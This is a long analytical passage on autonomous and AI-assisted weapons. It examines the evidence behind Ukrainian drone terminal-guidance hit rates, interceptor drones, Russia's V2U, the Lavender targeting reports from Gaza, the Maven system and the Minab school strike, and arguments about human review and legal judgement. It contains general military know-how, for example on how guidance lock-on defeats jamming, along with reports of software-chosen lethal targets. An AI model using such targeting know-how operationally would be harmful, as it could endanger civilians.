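Manufacturers described VGI-9 to CSIS as one of the most widely used guidance systems. Before the mission, the pilot enters a code so that the enemy can't use the targeting function if they capture the drone. He flies to the area by video, and his screen shows the signal-to-noise ratio. If jamming gets bad on the way, he can switch on a kind of cruise control, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. He then looks for a target himself, using an enlarged section of the picture.

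Once the pilot has found a target, he activates the lock. The software then repeatedly finds the marked object in the newest video frame, compares the object's position with the drone's course, and adjusts the motors to reduce the difference. It does this without the radio link, but while the link lasts, the pilot can still adjust the drone's path, for instance towards a tank's thinner armour.

The drone flies itself for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*. If the pilot locks on to a target from 500 metres away, the drone is still outside a 250-metre jamming bubble, and the jamming starts too late to stop the attack.

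Simpler systems lock on to a patch of pixels and lose the target when the patch changes. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that shadows and tree lines can break such a lock. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for roughly $70 that uses a neural network to keep recognising the target as its appearance changes. The pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target, such as a truck, and the module takes over.

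After locking onto a target from 1 km away, the drone may fly for 50 seconds with nobody able to call it off. Designers can prevent this by making a drone destroy itself if its link breaks. Blaze, an interceptor drone from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, does this, according to UNIAN. The design gives up some hits so that the operator can still call off an attack.

### Where the hit rates come from

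According to CSIS's 2025 report, autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS bases these figures on agreement among several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies. It doesn't give the number of flights, the dates or the units involved, so the figures are informed estimates that others can't check.

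Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the manufacturer The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that its products had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%, but he called the results preliminary. He has an obvious interest in reporting a high figure. CSIS also interviewed him, so his figure may not be independent of the CSIS estimate.

In the CSIS estimate, a strike can count as a success without destroying the target. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank or a trench but not its weakest point, and a tank can survive such a hit.

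The gain also depends on how skilled the operator was before. CSIS reports that ordinary FPV missions succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled operators reach 30–50%. A rate of 70–80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times what those skilled operators achieve. Much of the benefit may therefore be that an average soldier, with between half an hour and a day of training, can now do better than an expert could before.

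The two rates may be based on different sets of flights. In the invented example below, 40 of every 100 drones never reach the point where the pilot could lock on, because they crash, run into long-range jamming or find no target.

| | Pilot steers to the end | Software steers the last stretch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drones launched | 100 | 100 |
| Drones that get close enough to attack | 60 | 60 |
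| Drones that hit | 15 | 45 |
| Hits per launch | 15% | 45% |
| Hits per drone that gets close | 25% | 75% |

The hit rate triples whether it is measured per launch or per lock. But an officer who compares the old rate per launch, 15%, with the new rate per lock, 75%, will report a fivefold gain. If the CSIS figures do count every launch, no more than 20–30% of the guided drones can have failed on the way to the target. That is possible, but it would mean that at least six in ten of the failures before guidance was added happened on the final approach.

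Commanders may also have given the new modules to their best units first, or used them on clear days against large vehicles. To separate the modules' effect from these factors, a brigade could fit them to a random half of its drones and count every launch. The drones are cheap and pilots fly many of them, so a useful trial might take only weeks, but no public report describes one.

CSIS also says that one or two guided drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. This follows from the hit rates, so it isn't separate evidence for them. At a 12% success rate, each success takes about eight drones on average, and at 75% it takes 1.3. Breaking Defense estimated that giving AI guidance to about a million drones, half of a year's purchases, would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half the drones hit four times as often and the total number of drones stays the same,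 hits increase only 2.5-fold.

Later reporting has added praise but no better measurements. Zhluktenko calls target lock very useful. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, claims that interceptor drones succeed in more than 60% of missions, but it doesn't define success. Azhnyuk said that most Ukrainian interceptors still lacked AI guidance, so that success rate, if true, mostly reflects human steering. Interceptor pilots may do better than pilots at the front because they hunt over Ukrainian territory, further from Russian jammers.

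This kind of guidance has also reportedly performed poorly. Russia introduced it on its Lancet drone and then apparently dropped it, according to Breaking Defense. In a demonstration in western Ukraine, light rain blurred a self-guiding drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it found its target, a parked car. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report with the striking figures, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

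Even with these doubts, a large gain is plausible. The software removes two known causes of failure, losing the link to the pilot and unsteady manual control, and soldiers who could go back to manual flying keep asking for the software.

### Steering and choosing

An attack succeeds only if a person or software chooses a proper target and the drone then hits it. Terminal guidance improves the chance of a hit. The table shows what might happen to 100 drones, using hit rates of 15% for human steering and 75% for software. The figures for how often a person or software chooses a proper target are invented.

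| Who chooses | Who steers | Proper choices | Proper targets hit | Wrong objects hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | Pilot | 95% | 14 | 1 |
| Pilot | Software | 95% | 71 | 4 |
| Software | Software | 80% | 60 | 15 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from automating the steering. Letting software choose the target as well makes the results worse in this example, though software that chose correctly 99% of the time would make them slightly better. The reported rise to 70–80% can't show which case is closer to the truth, because a pilot chose the target both before and after the change. The rise strongly supports automatic steering, if the figures are roughly right, but it is very weak evidence for removing human target selection.

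Better steering also makes the pilot's mistakes deadlier. In the first two rows, the pilot chooses the wrong target equally often, but the drone hits about five times as many wrong objects when software flies it. Without the software, a drone sent at a farmer whom the pilot mistook for a soldier had a good chance of crashing in a field.

Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software on Ukrainian drones can tell a tank from a person, but that telling a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, is still an unsolved problem. She partly blames training data from cheap analogue cameras. Pilots also find these distinctions hard, but they may know from their unit's maps and radio traffic that no Ukrainian patrol is out.

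The pilot's choice may become less independent. Martyshchenko and Kuzakov's Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) quotes someone who praises software that spots a target a kilometre away and draws a box around it when the person may not see it at all. A pilot who locks on to whatever is in the box is approving the software's proposal. He is in the same position as the volunteers who judged aircraft with an adviser's help, but has less time.

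The comparison changes when a drone is beyond radio range, because the alternative to letting it choose its own target may be no attack, or one on fixed coordinates. In the example, software that handles the whole attack hits 60 proper targets and 15 wrong objects, while not attacking hits nothing. Whether the attack is worth making depends on what the wrong objects are, which may be wrecks and decoys in a trench system that civilians left two years ago, or buses in a city.

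### Octopus and other interceptors

Interceptor drones hunt other drones, mainly the Shahed type that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. Octopus, which Britain developed with Ukraine, is a cylinder with four propellers at the tail and a sensor in the nose. *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says that image recognition guides the drone to its target in the final phase of flight and makes a hit significantly more likely, but the commentary gives no hit rate.

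The Cipher Brief says Octopus doesn't need human approval for each intercept, which goes further than RUSI's account. But Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon that Ukraine's defence ministry requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. All three accounts could be true if Octopus can work without approval but crews don't use it that way, though nobody has published how crews use it.

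Ukraine ordered 8,000 of these interceptors in April 2026 (Fenbert, 2026, *Kyiv to buy 8,000 Octopus interceptor drones for Ukrainian military*). The ministry said they had shown "consistent effectiveness" by day and night and under jamming, but again gave no figures.

The case for letting a weapon choose its own target is stronger for targets in the air than for targets on the ground. A Shahed has a distinctive shape, carries nobody, and will usually hit something in a city if nobody stops it. Faster Russian drones can also cut the reaction time of mobile fire groups, the gun crews who shoot at drones from the ground, from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. Six seconds may be enough to approve a shot, but not to investigate a doubtful object. The main danger is that the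 interceptor attacks a friendly aircraft or drone, and the Patriot and Gettysburg cases show how easily air defences can do this.

Removing human approval may save little time. UNIAN reports that one Ukrainian company has automated 95% of an interceptor's engagement cycle. An operator picks the enemy drone and gives the order, and the system identifies it, tracks it and completes the interception. If picking the target takes three seconds of a five-minute flight, the operator accounts for 1% of the time.

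### The V2U and the Zaporizhzhia petrol station

Russia's V2U attack drone comes closer to a weapon without a human in the loop. Ukrainian military intelligence found that it carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial minicomputer, and navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored terrain photographs, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. McAuliffe dates its first reported use to early 2025 and writes that variants recovered late that year had no external communications equipment. She says the design lets the drone select and attack targets by itself after launch.

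The evidence is captured hardware, which shows what the V2U could do but not how often it found a real target, attacked a decoy or flew into a hillside.

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone of another type, a Molniya, killed three civilians beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One of them was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. In the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Ukrainian officers and drone experts said that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and the software then chose the exact aim point, most likely the propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way.

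Several findings support this account. According to Meduza's summary of the Times report (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas, and the fatal one flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. The Nvidia module was unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images and the code, which they said listed propane tanks among the targets. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were its own.

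Ukrainian officials supplied nearly all of the evidence. The two wrecks that reporters saw came from other drones, and the Times did not show the wreck of the fatal one. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone following a fixed route doesn't need one either. The analysis of the code is much better evidence, but no outside laboratory appears to have repeated it.

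If the account is right, people made the most important decision, which was to attack a petrol station in a city. The headline claim that AI alone guided the drone leaves this out. The software chose a spot within the station and then failed to steer round a building. A pilot might have avoided the wall and hit the propane, which could have killed more people. A pilot would have protected Bubynets only by calling off an attack that his own side had ordered. It is unknown what the drone would have done if it had recognised propane tanks in a neighbouring yard, which would be the real test of whether people or the software chose the target.

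Ukraine has tested similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as defence minister, said in July that Ukraine had used a drone in occupied Crimea that chooses its own targets without a radio link. Ukraine has not mass-produced it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a manufacturer's account of an earlier, one-off test near Bakhmut, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. McAuliffe doubts that those drones selected their targets, because other reports call them preprogrammed. An order to destroy everything also requires very little target selection, and its safety depends on the officer's judgement that nobody else was there.

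### How common each kind is

| Who chooses the target | Who steers the last stretch | Latest public information on numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Person | The vast majority of the nearly 2 million drones ordered in 2024 |
| Person | Software | About 10,000 confirmed in the 2024 orders, and many more since, but no reliable count |
| Software, within an area or site that people chose | Software | Tests and limited use, with no reliable count |

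Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. It isn't clear whether Ukraine reached that share. The Kyiv Independent calls AI fairly standard on FPV drones, mostly for the last stretch of the flight, but McAuliffe thinks drones with such functions are still a small percentage of the millions in use.

By August 2026, the defence ministry counted more than 70 systems with AI or machine vision in service and over 200 companies making AI drones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ЗСУ вже використовують десятки розробок з ШІ та машинним зором*. These figures don't include how many units of each product were sold, which may be ten or 10,000. RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект шукає цілі для ударів по ворогу* reports that the ministry eventually wants the technology on every front-line drone, with a person still making the final decision to strike. Zhluktenko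 says that every system now in the field largely keeps a human in the loop.

### Arguments over going further

Pilots have become prime targets. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and that front-line units often have only 50–60% of the soldiers they are supposed to have. Replacing pilots with software would leave fewer to recruit, train and protect. But Fedorov's more immediate goal was to let operators fly from anywhere in the country, which would protect them and still let them choose the target.

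Developers also want one person to run many drones. Azhnyuk hopes full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces by 100. In RBC-Ukraine's *Рої дронів та "розумна" навігація*, Dmytro Sofyna, who heads an AI company, describes operators moving from flying one drone to assigning a task to a group, whose software divides up the routes and roles. He also expects reaction times to fall severalfold when software takes over some of the steps between detecting a target and acting on it.

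Other people in the industry are more cautious. Andriy Chulyk of Sine Engineering, which makes guidance modules, compares the problem to self-driving cars, on which Tesla has spent ten years and enormous sums without making a product people can rely on. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 km alone could develop a fault and threaten friendly troops or civilians. Iryna Terekh, head of the missile and drone maker Fire Point, told UNN that a person should make the final decision, although her company's weapons can already recognise and approach a target without a link. According to the Kyiv Independent, there is no chance that Ukraine will soon let its long-range drones pick their own targets, because those drones spend so much time over Russian cities.

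These objections apply much more to choosing targets than to flying the drone, and flying takes most of the labour. Suppose a pilot needs ten minutes to fly each attack by hand, so he can make six an hour. If software flew the drones and he spent ten seconds choosing each target, he could direct up to 360 attacks an hour. That is 60 times as many, which is close to Azhnyuk's factor of 100, and a person would still choose every target. But ten seconds is very little time to find out who is in a van, and a commander who is short of pilots will be tempted to count the attacks without asking how well the pilots chose the targets.

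## People who approve machine-generated targets in large numbers

One Israeli intelligence officer says he spent not far from ten seconds on each person that software proposed as a target in Gaza. He only had to approve the targets. The public evidence about such work comes from anonymous participants, official statements and descriptions of one unpublished inquiry. None of it includes a count of the wrong targets that reviewers caught.

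### Lavender

On 3 April 2024 the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's army was using software called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six anonymous intelligence officers had described it to the reporter, Yuval Abraham. +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's story relies largely on the same officers.

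*Lavender Unveiled* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes an officer who said he spent "20 seconds for each target", did dozens a day and was a "stamp of approval". He checked whether each target was a man, because officers assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake. Officers didn't have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone, although the army knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases (Longreads, 2024, quoting the report).

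That error rate came from a test of the software. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its choices by hand, and the army then let officers adopt the software's lists automatically, according to the report's text as reposted by the polling site iSideWith. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the true rate was probably between 7% and 14%. The records they checked the names against matter more than the sample size. If they used the same phone records and old files as the software, they would have missed any errors in them.

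The 10% error rate is the share of marked people who didn't belong on the list, so the precision is 90%. At its peak the system had marked 37,000 people, according to a source quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of them were there by mistake. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, so the software would have wrongly marked less than 0.2% of them, which an engineer could truthfully report as the false-alarm rate.

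Checking whether each target was a woman would have removed few of these errors. According to one officer, whose account Common Dreams relayed, mistakes arose when a marked man gave his phone to a relative or a stranger and the software kept tracking the phone. If the new owner was also a man, he passed the check. If 100 marked people included ten marked by mistake, two of them women, the check would remove the two women and leave eight errors among the remaining 98 people.

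The Israeli army disputes much of this. It told the Guardian that the supposed system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

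The accounts contradict each other on whether software marked people as militants. They conflict less about the review, because the army described its rules and the officers described their working days. A directive to check each target doesn't show how long the checks took. Logs of when each officer opened and approved each file would be better evidence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded in mid-2024 that outsiders couldn't fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggested the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding concerns the tools' design and inputs and doesn't provide a second measurement of the error rate.

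The officers also gave a reason for the hurry. They said that before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army was stricter about whom it targeted in this way, and several people discussed each individual target and a legal adviser signed it off. After the attack, one source said, superiors shouted at them to "bring us more targets". If these accounts are right, the army widened the category of targets, cut the checks and adopted the software's lists within a few weeks. The software made such a long list possible, but the orders may have done more to reduce the review to 20 seconds.

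### Avengers

Ukraine's Avengers platform searches drone and camera video for Russian equipment and sends its results to Delta, a command system. According to The Cipher Brief, Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people then validate the targets and allocate scarce munitions. The article names no official or document as the source of that number. "Up to" suggests a peak, and the article doesn't explain whether a tank filmed by three drones counts once or three times, so the figure is better read as a claim about the software's capacity than as a count of targets.

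Reviewers need to check only those of the 12,000 assets that their side can attack. Reviewing all of them for five minutes each takes 1,000 hours a week, as in the earlier queue example. If Ukraine had the shells and drones to attack 1,500 of them, reviewing only those would take 125 hours, or a week's work for three or four people. A person or a program has to rank the assets first, and a poor ranking would waste ammunition on minor targets, but it wouldn't by itself cause an unreviewed attack.

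The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may approve whatever the software proposes. It cites Gaza but gives no approval figures from Ukraine. It recommends limiting how many priority alerts one person receives, merging duplicates, and treating an approval rate near 100% as a warning sign.

If a share p of the proposed targets is wrong and reviewers reject a share s, they catch at most s/p of the errors, even if every rejection is correct. For example, if 10% of the proposals are wrong and reviewers reject 1%, they catch at most one error in ten. An army that has measured its software's error rate on a sample can calculate this limit from its approval records, without waiting for an investigation of a bad strike.

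### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within about a week. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after one month, which averages more than 400 a day and is consistent with the CSIS estimate. These figures cover only targets struck, and nobody has published how many targets the software proposed or how many of them humans rejected.

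The central software in the campaign was the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven's image recognition and now combines more than 150 sources of data. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, told Manson that AI first screened incoming data so that human analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. Newsmax reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

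On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by mid-October, and officials planned to withhold it until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials in a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other outlets have repeated those officials' statements, but this doesn't confirm them further.

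The evidence is strongest for outdated intelligence as a cause. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show walls between the school and the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. Outsiders can check those images without relying on the officials. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

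The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that targeting staff used a satellite image about seven years old that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture, unless the staff's image was somewhat older than reported or too poor to show a painted playground.

Human review also failed, since the site passed through a process that traditionally includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Six reviewers who each independently caught half of all errors would together miss fewer than 2%. But if all six trusted the same database entry, they would have been little more likely to catch an error in it than a single reviewer.

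In recent years, specialists in civilian harm had routinely mapped the civilians around proposed targets, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of their units, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. If each target took an hour, ten people could have checked 1,000 targets in two and a half weeks, while one person would have needed almost six months. The officials couldn't say whether such a review would have raised doubts about the school, but it seems likely, because the team's job included finding out who was there.

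The case against the software is weaker. Staff fed the wrong entry into Maven, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists took several minutes instead of hours. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although the officials didn't know why. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts may be right, because software can work as designed while people skip a check they wrongly believe it performs.

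Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has caught some anomalies. If so, software could help catch errors made by people or contained in databases, without having any authority to approve a strike.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, according to the Los Angeles Times. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The first finding covers the whole process, so it doesn't establish how much Maven contributed to the failure. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted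 Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, the missiles would have hit the same building without that person in the loop.

### Hill and Gerras's argument

Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, make the fullest case that human approval will become nominal. Their essay is dated 2026 on the college's website, but they probably wrote it earlier, because they treat a November 2023 speech as current policy and their latest datable evidence is from the Lavender reports of April 2024. Their argument has five steps.

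1. Sensors, large numbers of unmanned weapons and networked operations will demand more decisions, and more complex ones, in less time. People will also have less control over the clock.
2. People can't decide that fast, so decisions pile up. Each late decision makes the next ones more out of date.
3. People under this pressure can ask for help, give up or improvise. Help is scarce when everyone needs it, and military culture discourages giving up, so they improvise.
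4. They approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the software, or change its settings without permission, for example so that it handles more cases alone.
5. The software then makes decisions it was only meant to inform, while the army still claims to have a human in the loop.

Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems that can make lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable. Their title refers to an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which two workers can't wrap chocolates as fast as a conveyor belt delivers them, so they hide the rest in their clothes and mouths. When the supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates, she has the belt sped up.

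The middle of the argument matches the Lavender accounts well. An officer quoted in the essay said that "the targets never end" and that another 36,000 were waiting. Adopting a whole list after checking a sample is a form of bundling, and a 20-second approval is deference, much like that of the volunteers who followed a robot's random advice. But Lavender is the essay's only wartime example, so the match doesn't independently confirm the theory. Hill and Gerras offer only hypothetical examples of unauthorised changes to settings.

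In research by Shane Schweitzer and others, people judged job applicants as less capable of complex thought and emotion when told that an algorithm had selected them. A similar effect on people reviewing a target list would be dangerous. One Israeli source said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier. But hiring is very different from bombing, and the source was describing his own feelings after losing people in the attack.

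The first step is doubtful for fixed targets. A ship's crew has to react before an incoming missile hits, but in Gaza the pressure reportedly came from superiors, and in Iran the administration had ordered an overwhelming first day. The supervisor in the television scene could also have slowed the belt. The third step depends on nobody being free to help during the crisis, but an army decides months earlier how many reviewers to train.

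Even if every step of the argument is true, removing the person would not necessarily improve the results. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names takes 206 hours. Removing the officers would have saved that time, but it would have put any women they had rejected back on the list and corrected none of the 3,700 errors. Kahn agrees that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, but she recommends better testing, training and doctrine.

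### Other ways to clear the queue

An army can shorten the software's list of targets by setting a stricter threshold. This would drop some real targets, but that may not matter much if the last thousand contribute little to winning. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. That is a reason not to measure success by the number of targets, though it doesn't prove that fewer strikes would have worked as well, since much else affects a war.

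More reviewers would also help. Checking each of the 37,000 names for five minutes would take about 3,080 hours, which 50 people could finish in a week and a half. An hour per name is not excessive before an attack on someone's home, but it would take the same team more than four months, so it would require many more people or a shorter list.

When many errors have the same cause, people can review the rules instead of each target. A rule might require recent evidence that a phone is still with its owner, or a satellite image less than six months old for every building. Software can check thousands of files against both rules. The sample test of Lavender was a review of this kind. If the officers are right, it revealed a serious problem and the army went ahead anyway. A useful review needs an error limit, set beforehand, above which attacks stop. It also needs new samples, since a phone that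 was with its owner in October may be with his brother in December.

### A five-second minimum

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Systems such as Trophy that stop incoming munitions would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule when necessary. Individual military services could require a longer delay, for example in areas where many civilians live.

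The number comes mostly from research on drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers who had less than about three seconds couldn't build even a minimal understanding of the situation, and understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. ARI bases its upper limit on combat-identification studies in which identification got significantly worse when position data arrived ten seconds late. Those studies are a weak basis for a limit on thinking time, because a reviewer can think for ten seconds while the data stay current. ARI also says that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British board of inquiry put it at about a minute.

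ARI acknowledges the main objection, that a mandatory delay would give China or Russia an advantage if their weapons attacked at machine speed. It answers that American systems already work with delays in their data links, and that the exemptions cover cases where seconds decide the outcome. This answer works for most strikes but is incomplete when two groups of drones attack each other, because neither side's drones are incoming munitions in the ordinary sense. A commander might then have to waive the rule for the whole battle.

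The rule wouldn't slow a large campaign much. Spending five seconds on each of Avengers' 12,000 weekly detections would take less than 17 hours of work, and several people can review at once.

A bigger weakness is that five seconds is so short. The Israeli officer took four times as long and still thought he contributed nothing. A timer can't make a reviewer open the file, and after a few hundred targets he may just wait for it to run out. For a house or a school, requiring the reviewer to consult a second source would help more than requiring a minimum time.

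### What waiting costs

Delay in approving a target costs something only if the target may leave, fire or lose its importance in the meantime. If it stays for an average time T and is equally likely to leave at any moment, then

chance of losing it during a delay d = 1 − e^(−d/T).

The average stays in the table are invented.

| Target | Average stay | Lost in 5 seconds | Lost in 5 minutes | Lost in 1 hour |
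| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile rocket launcher | 20 minutes | 0.4% | 22% | 95% |
| Man visiting a house | 8 hours | 0.02% | 1% | 12% |
| Weapons in a depot | 10 days | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| The depot building | Permanent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the man in the house, a five-minute review loses about 1% of correct attacks. Suppose 10% of the names are wrong, the reviewer rejects no correct ones, and a wrong attack does as much harm as a correct one does good. Under the break-even rule, she then needs to catch only about 9% of the errors. Even the check for women would meet that threshold if it caught 20% of them, so a commander should ask how many more errors a longer review would catch.

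Delaying a strike can lose the advantage of surprise, even when the target is a building. American planners wanted the first strikes to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and boats or missiles left out of the first wave might be gone by the second. But people can review buildings before the war starts, when an extra hour of checking doesn't delay a strike. Central Command could have examined the Minab site in any of the years after the walls went up. Early approvals go out of date, so someone, or the software, would also have to check each one against a recent image shortly before launch.

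## Whether legal and moral judgement needs a person

Even a check made just before launch can go out of date, because a cruise missile may fly for up to 15 minutes. If civilians arrive during that time, the attack may be wrong even though the missile hits what its crew aimed at.

### A bus beside a radar truck

Suppose an army fires a missile at an enemy radar truck on an empty road outside a town. The missile has a camera and a radio link. Forty seconds before impact, a bus stops beside the truck and 20 people get off.

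The law of war imposes three duties here, set out in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. The bus doesn't change the answer under this rule, because the truck is still a lawful target and nobody is aiming at the passengers. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage the attacker expects. Precaution means doing everything feasible to spare civilians, including calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the attack would break either of the other two rules.

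Software can measure much of this. It can locate the bus, count the passengers and estimate the blast. If each passenger has a 60% chance of being killed by the warhead, the expected toll is 12, and software will probably work that out faster than an officer can.

Whether 12 deaths are excessive is a different kind of question. If the radar is helping to shoot down aircraft, an officer can try to estimate how many aircrew its destruction would save, but if destroying it lets the army cross a river a day sooner, there is no agreed rate for converting that day into lives. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) discusses a proposal to express all military gains as lives saved. He replies that this isn't always possible, and that choosing the numbers already involves a value judgement.

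Precaution can sometimes make the weighing unnecessary. The crew could steer the missile into a field and fire another after the bus has left. They would lose a missile and perhaps the target, and they could do this only if the designers had made the missile steerable in flight.

Software could also do this by itself, following a rule such as "divert if more than three civilians are within 30 metres". The officer who chose the number three did the weighing before launch, without knowing about this bus. She might have chosen a higher number if she had known that the radar was about to guide an attack on her own side's transport aircraft.

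### Heller's argument

Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, thinks such problems don't justify keeping a person in control. His argument runs as follows.

1. The right standard for an autonomous weapon is whether it obeys the law of war at least as well as human soldiers do.
2. Critics compare it with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons clearly and sets fear and anger aside.
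3. Real soldiers are biased, afraid and tired, and training does little to change that.
4. Most of the law depends on things an attacker can observe, and sensors and software are getting better at observing them.
5. Machines will struggle to weigh proportionality in some settings, but there is no reason to think people do it better.
6. Autonomous weapons will therefore come to comply better than people.

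Heller adds that states would then have a legal duty to use them, because the 1977 protocol requires constant care to spare civilians.

Many critics accept the first premise, but it does not specify which soldier to use as the standard, and it omits the option of a person working with software. Suppose a soldier alone wrongly attacks civilians in 6% of doubtful cases, software alone in 4%, and software with a well-informed reviewer in 2%. The software meets Heller's standard, yet removing the reviewer would double the number of wrong attacks. The experiments on supervisors show that a reviewer can also make results worse, so an army would have to test the software with and without one.

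The second premise is a fair criticism. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and argued that a person would understand the scene but a machine might not. Heller asks what happens if the soldier hasn't slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die. But he concedes that if the guns look real and the mother doesn't shout anything clear, a person is better able than a machine to recognise that the children are playing.

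But Heller's comparison is uneven too, because it compares today's soldiers with machines that may exist in the future. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody has systematically compared soldiers and machines on compliance with the law, so the conclusion is still a forecast. They propose listing the tasks that each rule requires, such as telling a sickle from a rifle, and measuring people and machines on each one.

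The third premise has the best evidence. Heller cites a 1993 experiment in which trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They neglected base rates and gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions, and the experienced officers were as biased as the trainees. In other experiments, participants mistakenly shot Black suspects more often than white ones. They could tell guns from phones equally well in both cases, but they used a lower threshold of certainty for shooting a Black man. Software also uses thresholds, and the people who set them or label the training pictures can build in the same bias.

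Soldiers' fear is a better reason for using machines, since a robot can wait to see whether a man is really reaching for a weapon. But a remotely operated robot can wait too, because its operator isn't in danger. Remote operation removes much of the soldier's fear while leaving the decision to him, though he may still be tired or angry.

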